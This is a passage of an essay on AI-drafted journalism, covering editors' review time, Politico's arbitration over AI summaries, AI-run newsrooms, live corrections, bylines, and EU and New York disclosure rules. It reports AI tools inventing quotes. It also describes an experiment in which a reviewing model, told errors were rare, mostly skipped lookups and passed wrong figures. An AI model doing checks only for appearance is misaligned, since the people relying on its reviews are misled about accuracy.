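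| Editors | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Faulty stories published from 200 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | 80% | 4 |
| Two | 4 | 66% | 7 |
| One | 2 | 42% | 12 |

Losing one of the three editors raises the number of faulty stories by about 70%, and the newsroom's output figures would not show the increase. The formula assumes that editors search without a plan. Editors who check accusations and casualties first will miss fewer serious faults than the table's estimates, even when they run out of time.

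Suppose, in the same model of review, that better AI cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 5%. An editor who is satisfied with the old result, in which 2% of drafts are published with a fault, now needs to catch only 60% of faulty drafts, and can do so in under three and a half minutes. Lijo shows that a reviewer who weighs checking time against the harm from errors would do exactly this. Better AI therefore saves time but leaves the published error rate unchanged, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the time. This is only roughly true under other assumptions about how people search for errors, but it means that a newsroom wanting fewer published errors from better AI has to protect its checking time deliberately.

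### Making review affordable

The simplest remedy is to produce fewer drafts. At 20 drafts an hour, two editors can keep up and spend six minutes on each. The Indian news site Scroll requires a human check, so it limits its AI output to what its staff can verify, the head of its AI lab told the Reuters Institute's conference. NRK faced the same limit when it considered having AI fact-check 10,000 TikTok videos during the election campaign. Its staff could not have watched that many videos, and they could not have read that many fact checks either. A newsroom can work out how many drafts the editors on shift can check properly and cap the system at that number. Some minor stories will go unreported, which is usually better than publishing them unchecked.

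Narrower tasks are quicker to check because they produce fewer claims. If the model drafts two paragraphs with six claims instead of four paragraphs with 12, tracing the claims takes two minutes, and the phone call brings the total to four. Two editors can then handle 30 drafts an hour without rushing. The small Norwegian newspaper Fjell-Ljom reached a similar view after trying AI on hundreds of stories in 2026. Vold (2026), writing with a colleague at the newspaper in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that the models invented quotes, mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources did. The errors arose where the task was unclear, the context was incomplete or nobody had decided where a person had to check. The newspaper now prefers fixed rules to generative AI where rules can do the job.

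Running automated checks first spares editors from reviewing drafts that software can reject. At Fjell-Ljom, the model repeatedly added quotes when summarising meeting minutes that contained none. Having the model check the quotes in its own answer reduced the problem. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools for journalists' documents, notes that such self-review catches some mistakes but costs more and can miss subtle ones.

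*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published health studies and asked an older model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also failed to detect swaps of two columns or two rows, an error similar to misattribution in a news story, and it cited page numbers to support the wrong entries.

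Newer models are better at catching errors, but only when they look up the claims. In Lijo's own experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model caught every wrong figure. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, because in most of those reviews it called the number unverified and then checked nothing. It did correct every error that its lookups exposed. Newsroom software should therefore require a lookup for every claim instead of letting the model decide how much to check.

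Automated checks can also make editors relax. If software stops half of the 20 faulty drafts, reviewers with an 80% catch rate will let two of the other ten through. If they trust the software and their catch rate drops to 60%, they will let four through, as many as without the software. Their rate could drop even if they stay as careful, because the faults the software missed may be harder to spot. The workload may not shrink much. If the software rejects one draft in six, 25 an hour will remain, enough to occupy two and a half editors. If it rewrites each rejected draft and sends it back, editors will still have 30 to review.

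The remaining remedy is to plant test errors in the queue. Someone changes a name or number in a sound draft and places the draft among the real ones, and the newsroom counts how many of these errors the editors catch. Airport security does the same by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The tests measure a newsroom's own catch rate and remind editors that drafts do contain errors. The publishing system has to block the test drafts automatically, because an editor who misses the error will try to publish the draft. Newsrooms should not run the tests in the first hour of a major attack.

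Small tests measure the catch rate only roughly. If editors catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. A newsroom that handles 30 real drafts an hour and adds one test draft for every 20 of them would collect 100 results in about 67 hours. The test drafts would take nine minutes of editor time an hour.

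Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the editors look better than they are. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewing model caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company, partly because those errors left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. A newsroom can reduce this problem by reusing errors from drafts it has had to correct. Fjell-Ljom plans a similar fixed set of journalistic tests for its software, to be rerun whenever a model, prompt or workflow changes.

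Some newsrooms will want to stop reviewing certain kinds of drafts once the model seems reliable. By Lijo's arithmetic, a newsroom needs at least 3/q thorough checks in a row that find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than a share q of drafts are faulty. For a limit of 1%, that is about 300 checks. The drafts must also be of the same kind, because 300 error-free drafts about road closures are no evidence that a draft about a shooting will be accurate.

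## Publishing live, reviewing afterwards and correcting

Some outlets already publish AI text before anyone on their staff has read it. Politico, an American political news site owned by Axel Springer, did this at the top of its homepage during two major events of the 2024 presidential campaign. Its journalists' union took the company to arbitration, which left an unusually full public record of what happened.

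### Politico's Live Summaries

During the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, Politico's homepage began showing Live Summaries, AI-generated summaries of the latest news from the event. Editorial staff had one hour's warning, according to Futurism. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate in October.

Futurism reports that the tool invented quotes and misspelled names. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) adds that one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars. Convention speeches and debates are on video, so an editor could probably have checked a quote from one in a minute or two.

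The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News. Its new contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing any AI tool that would materially change journalists' jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI that helped with newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*. The union filed its first grievance in August, before the debate.

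In March 2025 Politico launched a second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, which generated 500-word reports for paying subscribers from the site's archive. No editor reviewed these either, and one included the false claim that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. The arbitration covered both products, and on 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract.

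According to the union's summary of the arbitrator's findings in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico posted the Live Summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, and did not correct them despite factual errors, missing context and breaches of the stylebook. It also failed to give the union the required notice or a chance to bargain over the Live Summaries and the other product in the case.

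The arbitrator's criticisms were narrower than some of the union's. He wrote that AI "is the clear winner" for a publisher that wants speed and is willing to give up accuracy and accountability for it. If accuracy is the baseline, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which limits his judgement to two products. He also called some of Report-Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. It was the union that called the Live Summaries "error-riddled".

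In July 2025 the union complained that Politico had "quietly removed" errors, and in December it listed a finding that the summaries "were not corrected". Both can be true if someone deleted the faulty text without telling readers, as Futurism describes.

Management's main defence was that its experimental tools did not have to meet the newsroom's editorial standards. According to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its faulty reports as articles, he said no, because the information did "not reflect reality".

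This defence has some merit for Report-Builder. Politico told subscribers that the tool was a beta test and compared it to a search engine, and its product team fixed some of the errors that journalists reported, according to Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. But the argument is partly circular, since the lack of editorial review was one of the union's complaints. It is also much weaker for the Live Summaries, which appeared where Politico puts its most important news.

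MediaPost's *AI Fail* reports that the live tool, which it calls LETO, was under editorial control but updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up. This seems to contradict the finding that there was no human editing. Perhaps editors were in charge of the tool but had no time to read the text before it appeared.

After the ruling, the chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and the global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also wrote that Politico did "not plan on being left behind", according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025). After months of negotiation, the union announced in May 2026 that the company would close Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

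The ruling enforces one company's contract, so it does not bind newsrooms without a similar clause. It is also weak evidence about how accurate live AI text is, because nobody has published the number of summaries or the share with errors, and the models date from 2024. It is better evidence about Politico's publishing process, which put text on the homepage faster than anyone could read it and gave readers no correction when errors appeared.

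### What RuntimeWire's scoop shows

The strongest case for publishing fast is RuntimeWire's August 2026 scoop about OpenAI's agents. The site published it about six minutes after its founder, Ryan Merket, gave his system a transcript, and hours before Wired's report.

Merket told Gizmodo that he got the transcript through a photo he saw on X from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The photo contained a QR code for the live captions of the Black Hat conference. Merket followed the code, captured the captions and submitted them to his system, which researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked the story, according to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*. Nobody from RuntimeWire was at the conference, and the scoop began with Merket noticing a detail in a photo that many other people could see.

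The six minutes exclude the time Merket spent finding and capturing the captions but include the system's work, so he had less than six minutes to compare the draft with the transcript. That may have been enough for a short story from one source. But live captions often contain errors in names and numbers, and there was almost no time to ask Hugging Face for its side.

The scoop shows that a prepared system can turn a good primary source into a publishable story within minutes, but it is little evidence of how often such stories are right. People heard about this one because it was first and its main claim was true. A fast story with a wrong name in it might have attracted no attention. Judging the method would require knowing how many stories RuntimeWire publishes at this speed and how many contain errors, and those figures are not available.

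It is also unclear how much of Wired's delay was due to checking. Its reporter may have spent the time calling people, working on other stories or writing. Gizmodo found RuntimeWire's version flat, a play-by-play account without much insight. A plain account of who said what is a reasonable first version of breaking news, though the criticism would be fair for a feature.

Merket says that a few minutes' lead is worth nothing if the story presents uncertain claims as fact. In La Nación's interview *Ryan Merket*, he said that he would rather be second with evidence than first with a rumour. Software holds a story when the evidence is weak or it cannot attribute the central facts. The number of stories it has held would be a useful test of this policy.

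He chose the Black Hat story and decided to publish it, but it is less clear whether he reads every routine, low-risk story before it runs. His byline is on the site's stories, and its ethics page promises that the process "starts and ends with people". Arab48 reports that he sees his role as beginning before the writing, when he sets priorities and the rules that block weak stories. All of this could be true even if he doesn't read each draft.

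One advantage of a site like this is that outsiders can sometimes repeat its work. Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* argues that when the source is code or data, a newsroom can publish the material along with the process. This could help other people find errors after publication, if they check, but it would not help much with a story that depends on what a witness saw.

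### Who reads what at four other outlets

RuntimeWire is one of about 30 AI-run news operations in a database built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. The Reuters Institute interviewed people behind five of them for its feature *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises the feature and was itself drafted by AI and edited by a human. The other four outlets divide the work as follows.

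| Outlet | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Journal Métro, Montreal | The editor verifies every AI draft | No separate review described |
| Tucson Daily Brief, Arizona | The founder checks higher-stakes stories, while routine items run automatically | No separate review described |
| Moj Kraj, Croatia | Software scores each draft and rejects most of them | No separate review described |
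| Redazione Zero, Italy | AI verifiers can block a story | The publisher rules on complaints and corrections |

Journal Métro reviews everything before publication. An entrepreneur revived the title after it went bankrupt and hired one person, Olivier Robichaud, as editor. AI systems draft the routine news so that he can concentrate on more complicated local subjects, according to Vzglyad. If each draft took six minutes to check, 20 drafts would take him two hours. He also has to be awake to review them, so news of an overnight factory fire, for example, could be delayed.

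**Tucson Daily Brief** uses risk to decide which stories a person checks before publication. It automatically publishes routine items that its software collects from other sites' feeds, but its founder, the technology journalist Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. He says those drafts are about 90% ready. The remaining work could be improving a few verbs or correcting a wrong vote count, and only an error like the wrong count would make it dangerous to skip the check. Sorting by risk saves time, but someone has to notice when a routine item becomes more serious. For example, an item about a closed road may become a story about a death an hour later.

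At Moj Kraj, which covers more than 124 localities, software scores drafts on qualities such as neutrality and publishes those above a threshold. A high score does not prove accuracy, because a calm, neutral sentence can still give the wrong street. The site's largely official sources reduce this risk, but forty posts about smoke at a station would be much harder to assess.

No person reads stories at **Redazione Zero** before publication, and no one appears to read all of them afterwards. Readers can challenge a story and get an answer within 48 hours, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, alone decides whether to correct or withdraw it. Abu-Fadel reports that Salmeri told the Reuters Institute the system "does not rule on its own conduct". In practice the site relies on automated checks and a complaints procedure, and only stories that draw a complaint are sure to be read by a person. A two-day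 wait may be acceptable for a morning digest, but it is too long when a story gives a wrong casualty figure or names the wrong suspect.

The feature includes no independent check of any outlet's accuracy. Salmeri says his project team is still trying to understand how well the system can work.

### How to run a live story

A newsroom that publishes AI-assisted updates during an event needs a way to keep up with them. The procedure below is a proposal, not an outlet's documented practice. It continues the invented example of the warehouse fire, in which the editor removed a police inspector's name from the draft and kept a sentence about the arrest of an unnamed 34-year-old.

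| Time | What happens | What the newsroom does |
|---|---|---|
| 18:55 | The editor approves version 1 | Publishes it, sends a push alert and a social post about the fire and the arrest, and supplies two partner sites |
| 19:00 | The shift changes | The new editor accepts responsibility by name |
| 19:06 | The fire service confirms that everyone is out | Replaces the last sentence in version 2 |
| 19:15 | The inspector's post about the arrest disappears | Pauses updates, removes the sentence in version 3 and calls the police |
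| 19:24 | Police explain that the 34-year-old is a witness and that they have arrested nobody | Publishes a correction in version 4 and sends it everywhere the claim went |

Each version should keep its number, its time and the name of the editor who approved it. A single "updated" time at the top can still mislead readers. Version 2 is marked 19:06, but its casualty figure dates from the hospital's post at 18:38. The story should give the time of any figure likely to change, and the software should remind the editor to recheck it after, say, half an hour, even if no new post arrives.

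Drafting each update from the current list of checked claims is safer than rewriting the previous version of the story, because a model will probably keep any mistake in the version it rewrites. The system should also keep a record of what editors have taken out. Otherwise, the model could read the saved posts again at 19:06 and put the inspector back in as the suspect.

**The editor on duty** has to be one named person, because two editors can each assume that the other is watching. If nobody has accepted the shift, or the editor is busy, the system may prepare updates but should not publish them. For example, if three new posts arrive while the editor is on the phone, the software can combine them into one proposed update and wait. This avoids the problem at Politico, where editors reportedly had to try to keep up with the tool.

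The editor should see each proposed change beside its source and the sentence it replaces, so that small updates are quick to approve. Every few versions, though, someone needs to read the whole story for details that the updates have made out of date.

**Deleted and edited posts** are easy to miss because an editor who has already checked a post has little reason to open it again. Software can reopen each post every minute or two while the story is live and compare it with the saved copy. If each sentence in the story links to its sources, the software can also find every sentence that depends on a changed or deleted post.

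A deleted post may still be true. A press officer may be fixing a spelling mistake, or a witness may have had enough of abusive replies. The software may also have lost access to the platform, so it needs separate warnings for "cannot open" and "deleted". The editor's response in the meantime depends on the possible harm. The editor removes the arrest at once, because readers lose little by waiting nine minutes for it. If the fire service changed "eight engines" to "ten", the editor would just change the number.

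The newsroom also needs **one button to stop automatic updates**. It should stop new versions, scheduled alerts and queued social posts while leaving the last approved text online. Taking the story down should be a separate control, because removing a page during a fire may deprive people of safety advice. Any editor should be able to stop the updates, but only the editor on duty should restart them, after reading the current version. Updates can also stop automatically if a source for a serious claim disappears or the editor has not responded for 15 minutes. Staff should test the button on a quiet day.

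### Sending the correction

The newsroom first has to decide whether a change is a correction or an update. If it reported three patients at 18:55 and the hospital admits a fourth at 19:30, the first number was right at the time and the new one is an update. The arrest needs a correction because readers still believe something false, even though the newsroom accurately reported what the police had posted. The correction should repeat enough of the claim to be understood: "We reported at 18:55 that police had arrested a 34-year-old over the fire. Police now say the person is a witness and that they have arrested nobody." A person should write this note, preferably without asking the model to make it sound better.

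Correcting the web page reaches only readers who open it again. Many people who received the push alert will have read it without opening the story, so if the alert contained the error, the newsroom should send them a second one. On social media, a correction posted as a reply reaches some of the people who saw the original post. Deleting the post without a correction leaves those people misinformed, but leaving it up lets others share it, so the newsroom can publish the correction and then remove the faulty post.

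Partner sites may need more attention. Some import a story once and never check for changes, so version 1 will stay there indefinitely. The newsroom should send partners a correction that identifies the story and gives the old and new wording, and ask them to confirm that they have made the change. News agencies have long sent notices like this to their customers. If the correction concerns an accusation against an identifiable person, an editor should call any partner that does not reply.

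The newsroom also needs to correct its own archive. If a drafting tool retrieves version 1 next week as background for a story about fire safety, it may write about the arrest again, this time using the newsroom's published report as its source.

All this requires the system to record where each version went, including alerts, newsletters and audio bulletins. Compiling that list after finding an error would take time the editor doesn't have.

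### Why a low correction count proves little

Redazione Zero has published four corrections, Abu-Fadel reports, one of which involved a misinterpreted fact-check. That is a small number for a site that writes news every day. But it counts only the errors that somebody found and Salmeri agreed to correct. The expected number of corrections is

N × q × s,

where N is the number of stories, q is the share that contain an error and s is the share of those faulty stories that lead to a public correction. The last number can be very low. Someone has to notice the error, which usually means already knowing the truth, and then has to bother to report it. The outlet has to accept the complaint and publish a correction, not just change the text.

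Suppose that a site has published 1,000 stories and four corrections. All of these invented cases would fit:

| Stories with an error | Share of faulty stories corrected | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 200 | 2% | 4 |

Correction can fail, as it did with Politico's summaries, where errors disappeared from the homepage without a note and would not have appeared in any count of corrections. Even a large paper can be slow to publish a correction, as the New York Times was with its invented Poilievre quote. A small site has fewer readers who might notice an error. RuntimeWire announced 118,000 article reads in one month across all its stories, and few of those readers could have known whether a particular detail was wrong.

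The number of corrections can also rise because a newsroom has become more honest. An editor who answers every complaint and publishes every correction will look worse than one who ignores complaints. Managers who reward a low number give their staff a reason to fix errors without disclosing them.

A random audit measures errors better than a count of corrections does. Each month, someone who did not work on the stories can draw 100 at random and trace every claim to its source. If the auditor finds errors in eight stories and the newsroom had corrected only one of those, the correction count clearly misses many errors, although eight cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. If the auditor finds none, the newsroom can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its stories contain errors this kind of audit would detect.

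For live stories, the auditor should also check the early versions. The final text may be accurate only because an editor corrected it several hours after most people had read it.

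## Disclosure, bylines and responsibility for errors

Readers can learn from a correction which sentence was wrong, but they rarely learn that a language model wrote it. Newsrooms that publish AI drafts can label the story, credit it to a desk, describe their use of AI on a general policy page, or say nothing.

| Approach | Example | What readers learn from the story itself |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Hoodline's "AI Assisted" icon | AI helped in some way |
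| Desk byline | "Business Insider AI News Desk" | AI produced the story, and no reporter is credited |
| Policy page | Brown Brothers Media, owner of Space Daily | Nothing about AI, unless they look up the policy |
| No disclosure | Cleveland.com, when a reporter gathered the facts | The reporter's name |

A vague label is of limited use. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026), an article about a New York bill on AI in news, carries the icon and says the bill would require a human editor to review AI material before publication. Earlier versions of the bill included that requirement, but the version lawmakers passed does not. Readers who saw the icon had reason to be cautious in general, but they could not tell from it which claim to check.

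Business Insider's byline is clearer because it puts "AI News Desk" where readers expect a reporter's name, but it does not identify the editors who oversaw the stories. The site had also recently had trouble with a conventional byline. TheWrap reports that Business Insider removed two freelance essays by "Margaux Blanchard" in August 2025 because it could not verify the author's identity.

At Cleveland.com, the byline depends on how much the reporter did. According to CJR, an AI-drafted story normally carries only the reporter's name. A reporter who did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk", a name that doesn't mention AI either. Chris Quinn, the editor, told CJR that AI is a tool like Microsoft Excel, and that the paper never told readers when it had used Excel.

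His comparison of AI to a spreadsheet works well for transcription or for sorting a city budget, but it is weaker for drafting. A spreadsheet doesn't produce wording that readers attribute to the reporter, or invent details, such as a police cordon, that make a story sound complete. The old rewrite desk is a better precedent, since the reporter at the scene often got the byline for prose that a colleague had written. Quinn has also described the AI desk openly in letters to readers, but someone who finds a single story through a search engine probably won't have read them.

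### What a byline promises

A byline on a news report implies that the named person did the reporting, has read the published text and will answer questions about it. It has never guaranteed that they wrote every word, because editors routinely rewrite copy.

The September 2026 story that Cleveland.com published under Kaitlin Durbin's name while she was on her honeymoon failed on all these counts. Durbin asked on X whether the site thought it now owned her name. The correction, which Tobitt quotes, said that someone had added a reporter's byline in error but did not mention AI. The new byline was "Cleveland.com Express Desk", and only the desk's biography discloses that it uses AI tools and that staff review the results.

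It is probably easier to put the wrong name on an AI-drafted story than on a human-written one, because a person's draft usually arrives with its author's name, while someone has to choose a name for an AI draft.

Desk bylines can also mislead. A team can take responsibility for a weather report, but it can't have had the experience described in a personal essay. Brown Brothers Media admitted that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not identify real people. It now uses an "editorial team" byline for collective work and discloses AI use in its policies. Tobitt reports that Futurism nevertheless found what appeared to be fully AI-generated personal essays under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team".

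In August 2026, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write a column for the Wall Street Journal. He compared it to a calculator and said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The Journal defended him on the grounds that the opinion was his own. The same month, the Financial Times added a note to a Harvard economist's column because he had used AI to condense his draft, which the paper's rules forbid. Druckenmiller's defence is reasonable for an opinion, but a breaking story that says police have arrested someone has to be true, regardless of whose message it is.

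### How labels affect trust

Outlets have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a 2025 audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues examined 100 articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested the effect of disclosure in a 2024 experiment with 1,483 people in the United States, using real AI-generated news articles. People who saw an AI label rated the news organisation about half a point lower on an 11-point trust scale, but they did not judge the articles to be less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among people who already trusted news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it.

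Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments on headlines in 2024, with 4,976 participants in the US and the UK. An AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. In the second experiment, they found that the effect arose because participants assumed AI had written the headlines with no human supervision.

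That is indirect evidence that mentioning human review would reduce the loss of trust. The Reuters Institute's 2025 six-country survey on generative AI and news asked about human involvement more directly. In it, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people.

Surveys of this kind measure how people expect to react, which may differ from how they react to an actual story. This is also true of a Gallup survey that Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites. More than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if an outlet disclosed that AI had helped write the article, and 7% said they would trust it more.

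If AI-labelled articles do contain more errors, as the audit of newspapers suggests, readers are right to trust them less. But a bare label lowers trust in carefully checked stories as well as unchecked ones, and an outlet that hides its AI use avoids this loss of trust.

A more specific note could reduce this problem. For the invented warehouse fire, it might read: "AI software drafted this report from statements by the police, the fire service and the hospital. Our duty editor checked it against those statements before publication." The note should link to the statements and name the editor. Toff and Simon's result supports listing the sources, although none of these studies tested this wording on breaking news. The outlet must also be sure that the note's second sentence is true every time, because a false claim of human review is worse than no claim.

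### The EU rule in force

The European Union has enacted a disclosure rule in Article 50(4) of its AI Act. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose its artificial origin. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the duty falls away only if two conditions are both met:

- the text has undergone human review or editorial control
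- a person or an organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, publishers need not label older text retroactively. A grace period until 2 December covered only the machine-readable marks that makers of existing AI systems must add, so it did not apply to a newsroom's disclosure to readers. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

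The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) officially explain what counts as review. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission defines public interest broadly to include law enforcement, public security and public services, so most breaking news falls under it. Its examples include a storm warning on social media and a summary of an article about a town council's decision. An outlet outside the EU must also comply with the law if it foresees that people in the EU will read the text.

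According to the Commission, **human review** means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. **Editorial control** means that a responsible editor or similar authority has and uses the power to approve, change or reject the substance. A spelling check, an editorial policy on its own, an automated review or "cursory editorial approval" does not qualify.

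An editor who glances at the station draft for ten seconds and clicks "approve" would probably not meet the standard. The Commission expects substantive engagement as well as the power to reject the draft, and the publisher could argue only that the editor had the second. The guidelines set no minimum time, which is sensible because a report of a lottery result needs far less checking than a report of a fire.

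The Commission also lets media organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures, which creates some uncertainty. A newsroom might argue that quick approval is its normal procedure for short items. That argument would be weak if the procedure involves no fact-checking, but a court might have to decide. A record of who opened which source would be much better evidence than a policy document.

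Live desks could easily miss two consequences of the rule. First, the exception no longer applies if AI substantively changes the text after an editor approves it. If the model rewrites the warehouse story at 19:06 and the system publishes the new version automatically, that version needs a label even though an editor approved version 1. Second, a review an hour after publication comes too late, because readers must get the disclosure by the time they first see the text. A site such as Redazione Zero, where no person reads the stories before publication, must label those on matters of public interest, however many models check them.

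The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. But it does not have to label an AI draft that an editor has properly checked, so the lack of a label in the EU is not evidence that a person wrote the story.

### New York's bill

New York's proposed FAIR News Act is not yet law. It passed the state Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (Whittaker, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul must sign or veto it by 31 December 2026, and by early December she had not said which she would do. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later.

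The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The bill would apply to anything accessible in New York, which includes most news websites. The penalty would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and the state's attorney general could also ask a court to stop further violations.

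The bill's disclosure duty would not apply to content eligible for copyright registration, which could exempt many stories. American copyright protects human authorship, so a draft that an editor substantially rewrote would probably be eligible, while one approved unchanged probably would not. The bill does not specify how much of an article must be eligible. If one eligible paragraph is enough, few edited stories would need the notice.

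New York's exemption therefore depends on human writing, and the EU's on human review. The table covers only stories about matters of public interest for which a publisher takes editorial responsibility.

| What happens to the AI draft | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks every fact and changes nothing | No label | Probably a label |
| An editor rewrites the prose but checks no facts | Label | Probably no label |
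| An editor checks the facts and rewrites the prose | No label | Probably no label |
| Software checks the draft and publishes it | Label | Label |

The EU's test is more useful for breaking news, because a rewritten paragraph can still name the wrong suspect.

Journalists' unions support the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, argues in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that newsrooms can currently change or ignore their own guidelines at will. Hilke Schellmann of New York University sympathises with the aim but thinks "substantially" is so vague that a newsroom acting in good faith could misapply it.

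Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that requiring a notice would make publishers print the state's preferred message about a contested technology, and that a hostile official could use the requirement to seek court orders against critical outlets. Diane Kennedy, who leads the state's newspaper publishers' association, told Straight Arrow that an accurate story would have to carry a notice implying that it lacked credibility. Her concern is consistent with the experiments on trust, though a better-worded notice might do less damage.

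The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. That is plausible, since AI-generated text was much more common at small American papers than at large ones in 2025. Adding a notice takes very little effort, though, so most of the burden would come from deciding which stories need one.

Hochul's recent record is a poor guide to her decision on the FAIR News Act. On 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she objected to applying it to artistic work and saw possible conflicts with free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, although that includes entertainment programming.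 But it would regulate what publishers print, which makes the constitutional problem at least as serious.

### Voluntary codes and press councils

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media organisations that sign may apply their existing procedures. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with Article 50(4), which is legally binding whether or not an outlet signs.

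Press councils deal mainly with what an outlet publishes, regardless of how it was drafted. British publishers that choose to join the regulator IPSO agree to follow the Editors' Code. Its accuracy clause requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, and to correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. Publishing an invented quote can breach that clause whether the quote came from an AI draft or a reporter. Impress, a smaller British regulator, went further in guidance accompanying its 2023 code, asking publishers to use human editorial oversight to reduce the risk of publishing false AI content. Both rules apply only to publishers that have joined the relevant regulator, and neither has the force of a statute.

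### Defamation

Defamation law applies whether or not a story is labeled as AI-drafted. The details vary by country, but in England and the United States a publisher that repeats a defamatory claim is generally liable as if it had made the claim itself. A newsroom that publishes an AI draft therefore can't avoid liability by explaining that a model wrote it.

In the US, the person suing also has to show fault. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, such as a failure to make a basic check. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

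Suppose a newsroom had published the invented warehouse draft that named Inspector Karen Dunn as the suspect. An editor who approved it without opening her post would look negligent. But American courts usually treat police officers as public officials, who must prove actual malice to win a defamation suit. Carelessness alone doesn't meet that standard, so Dunn might lose. A warehouse worker wrongly named as the suspect would have an easier case. Dunn's case would be much stronger if an automated check had flagged her name and the editor had published it anyway, because the warning could help show that the editor had serious doubts.

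English law gives publishers a different defence, in which a newsroom can try to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A record of the sources opened and the calls made would help it do so, unlike a log showing a ten-second approval.

A ruling in favour of OpenAI offers newsrooms little protection. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Walters, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The journalist checked it and published nothing, whereas a newsroom that ran the claim as news would be presenting it to readers as true.

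Some countries, including Germany, protect publishers that rely on an established news agency's copy, but it would be hard to argue for the same protection when the copy comes from a language model that is known to invent quotes.

### The reporter, the editor and the managers

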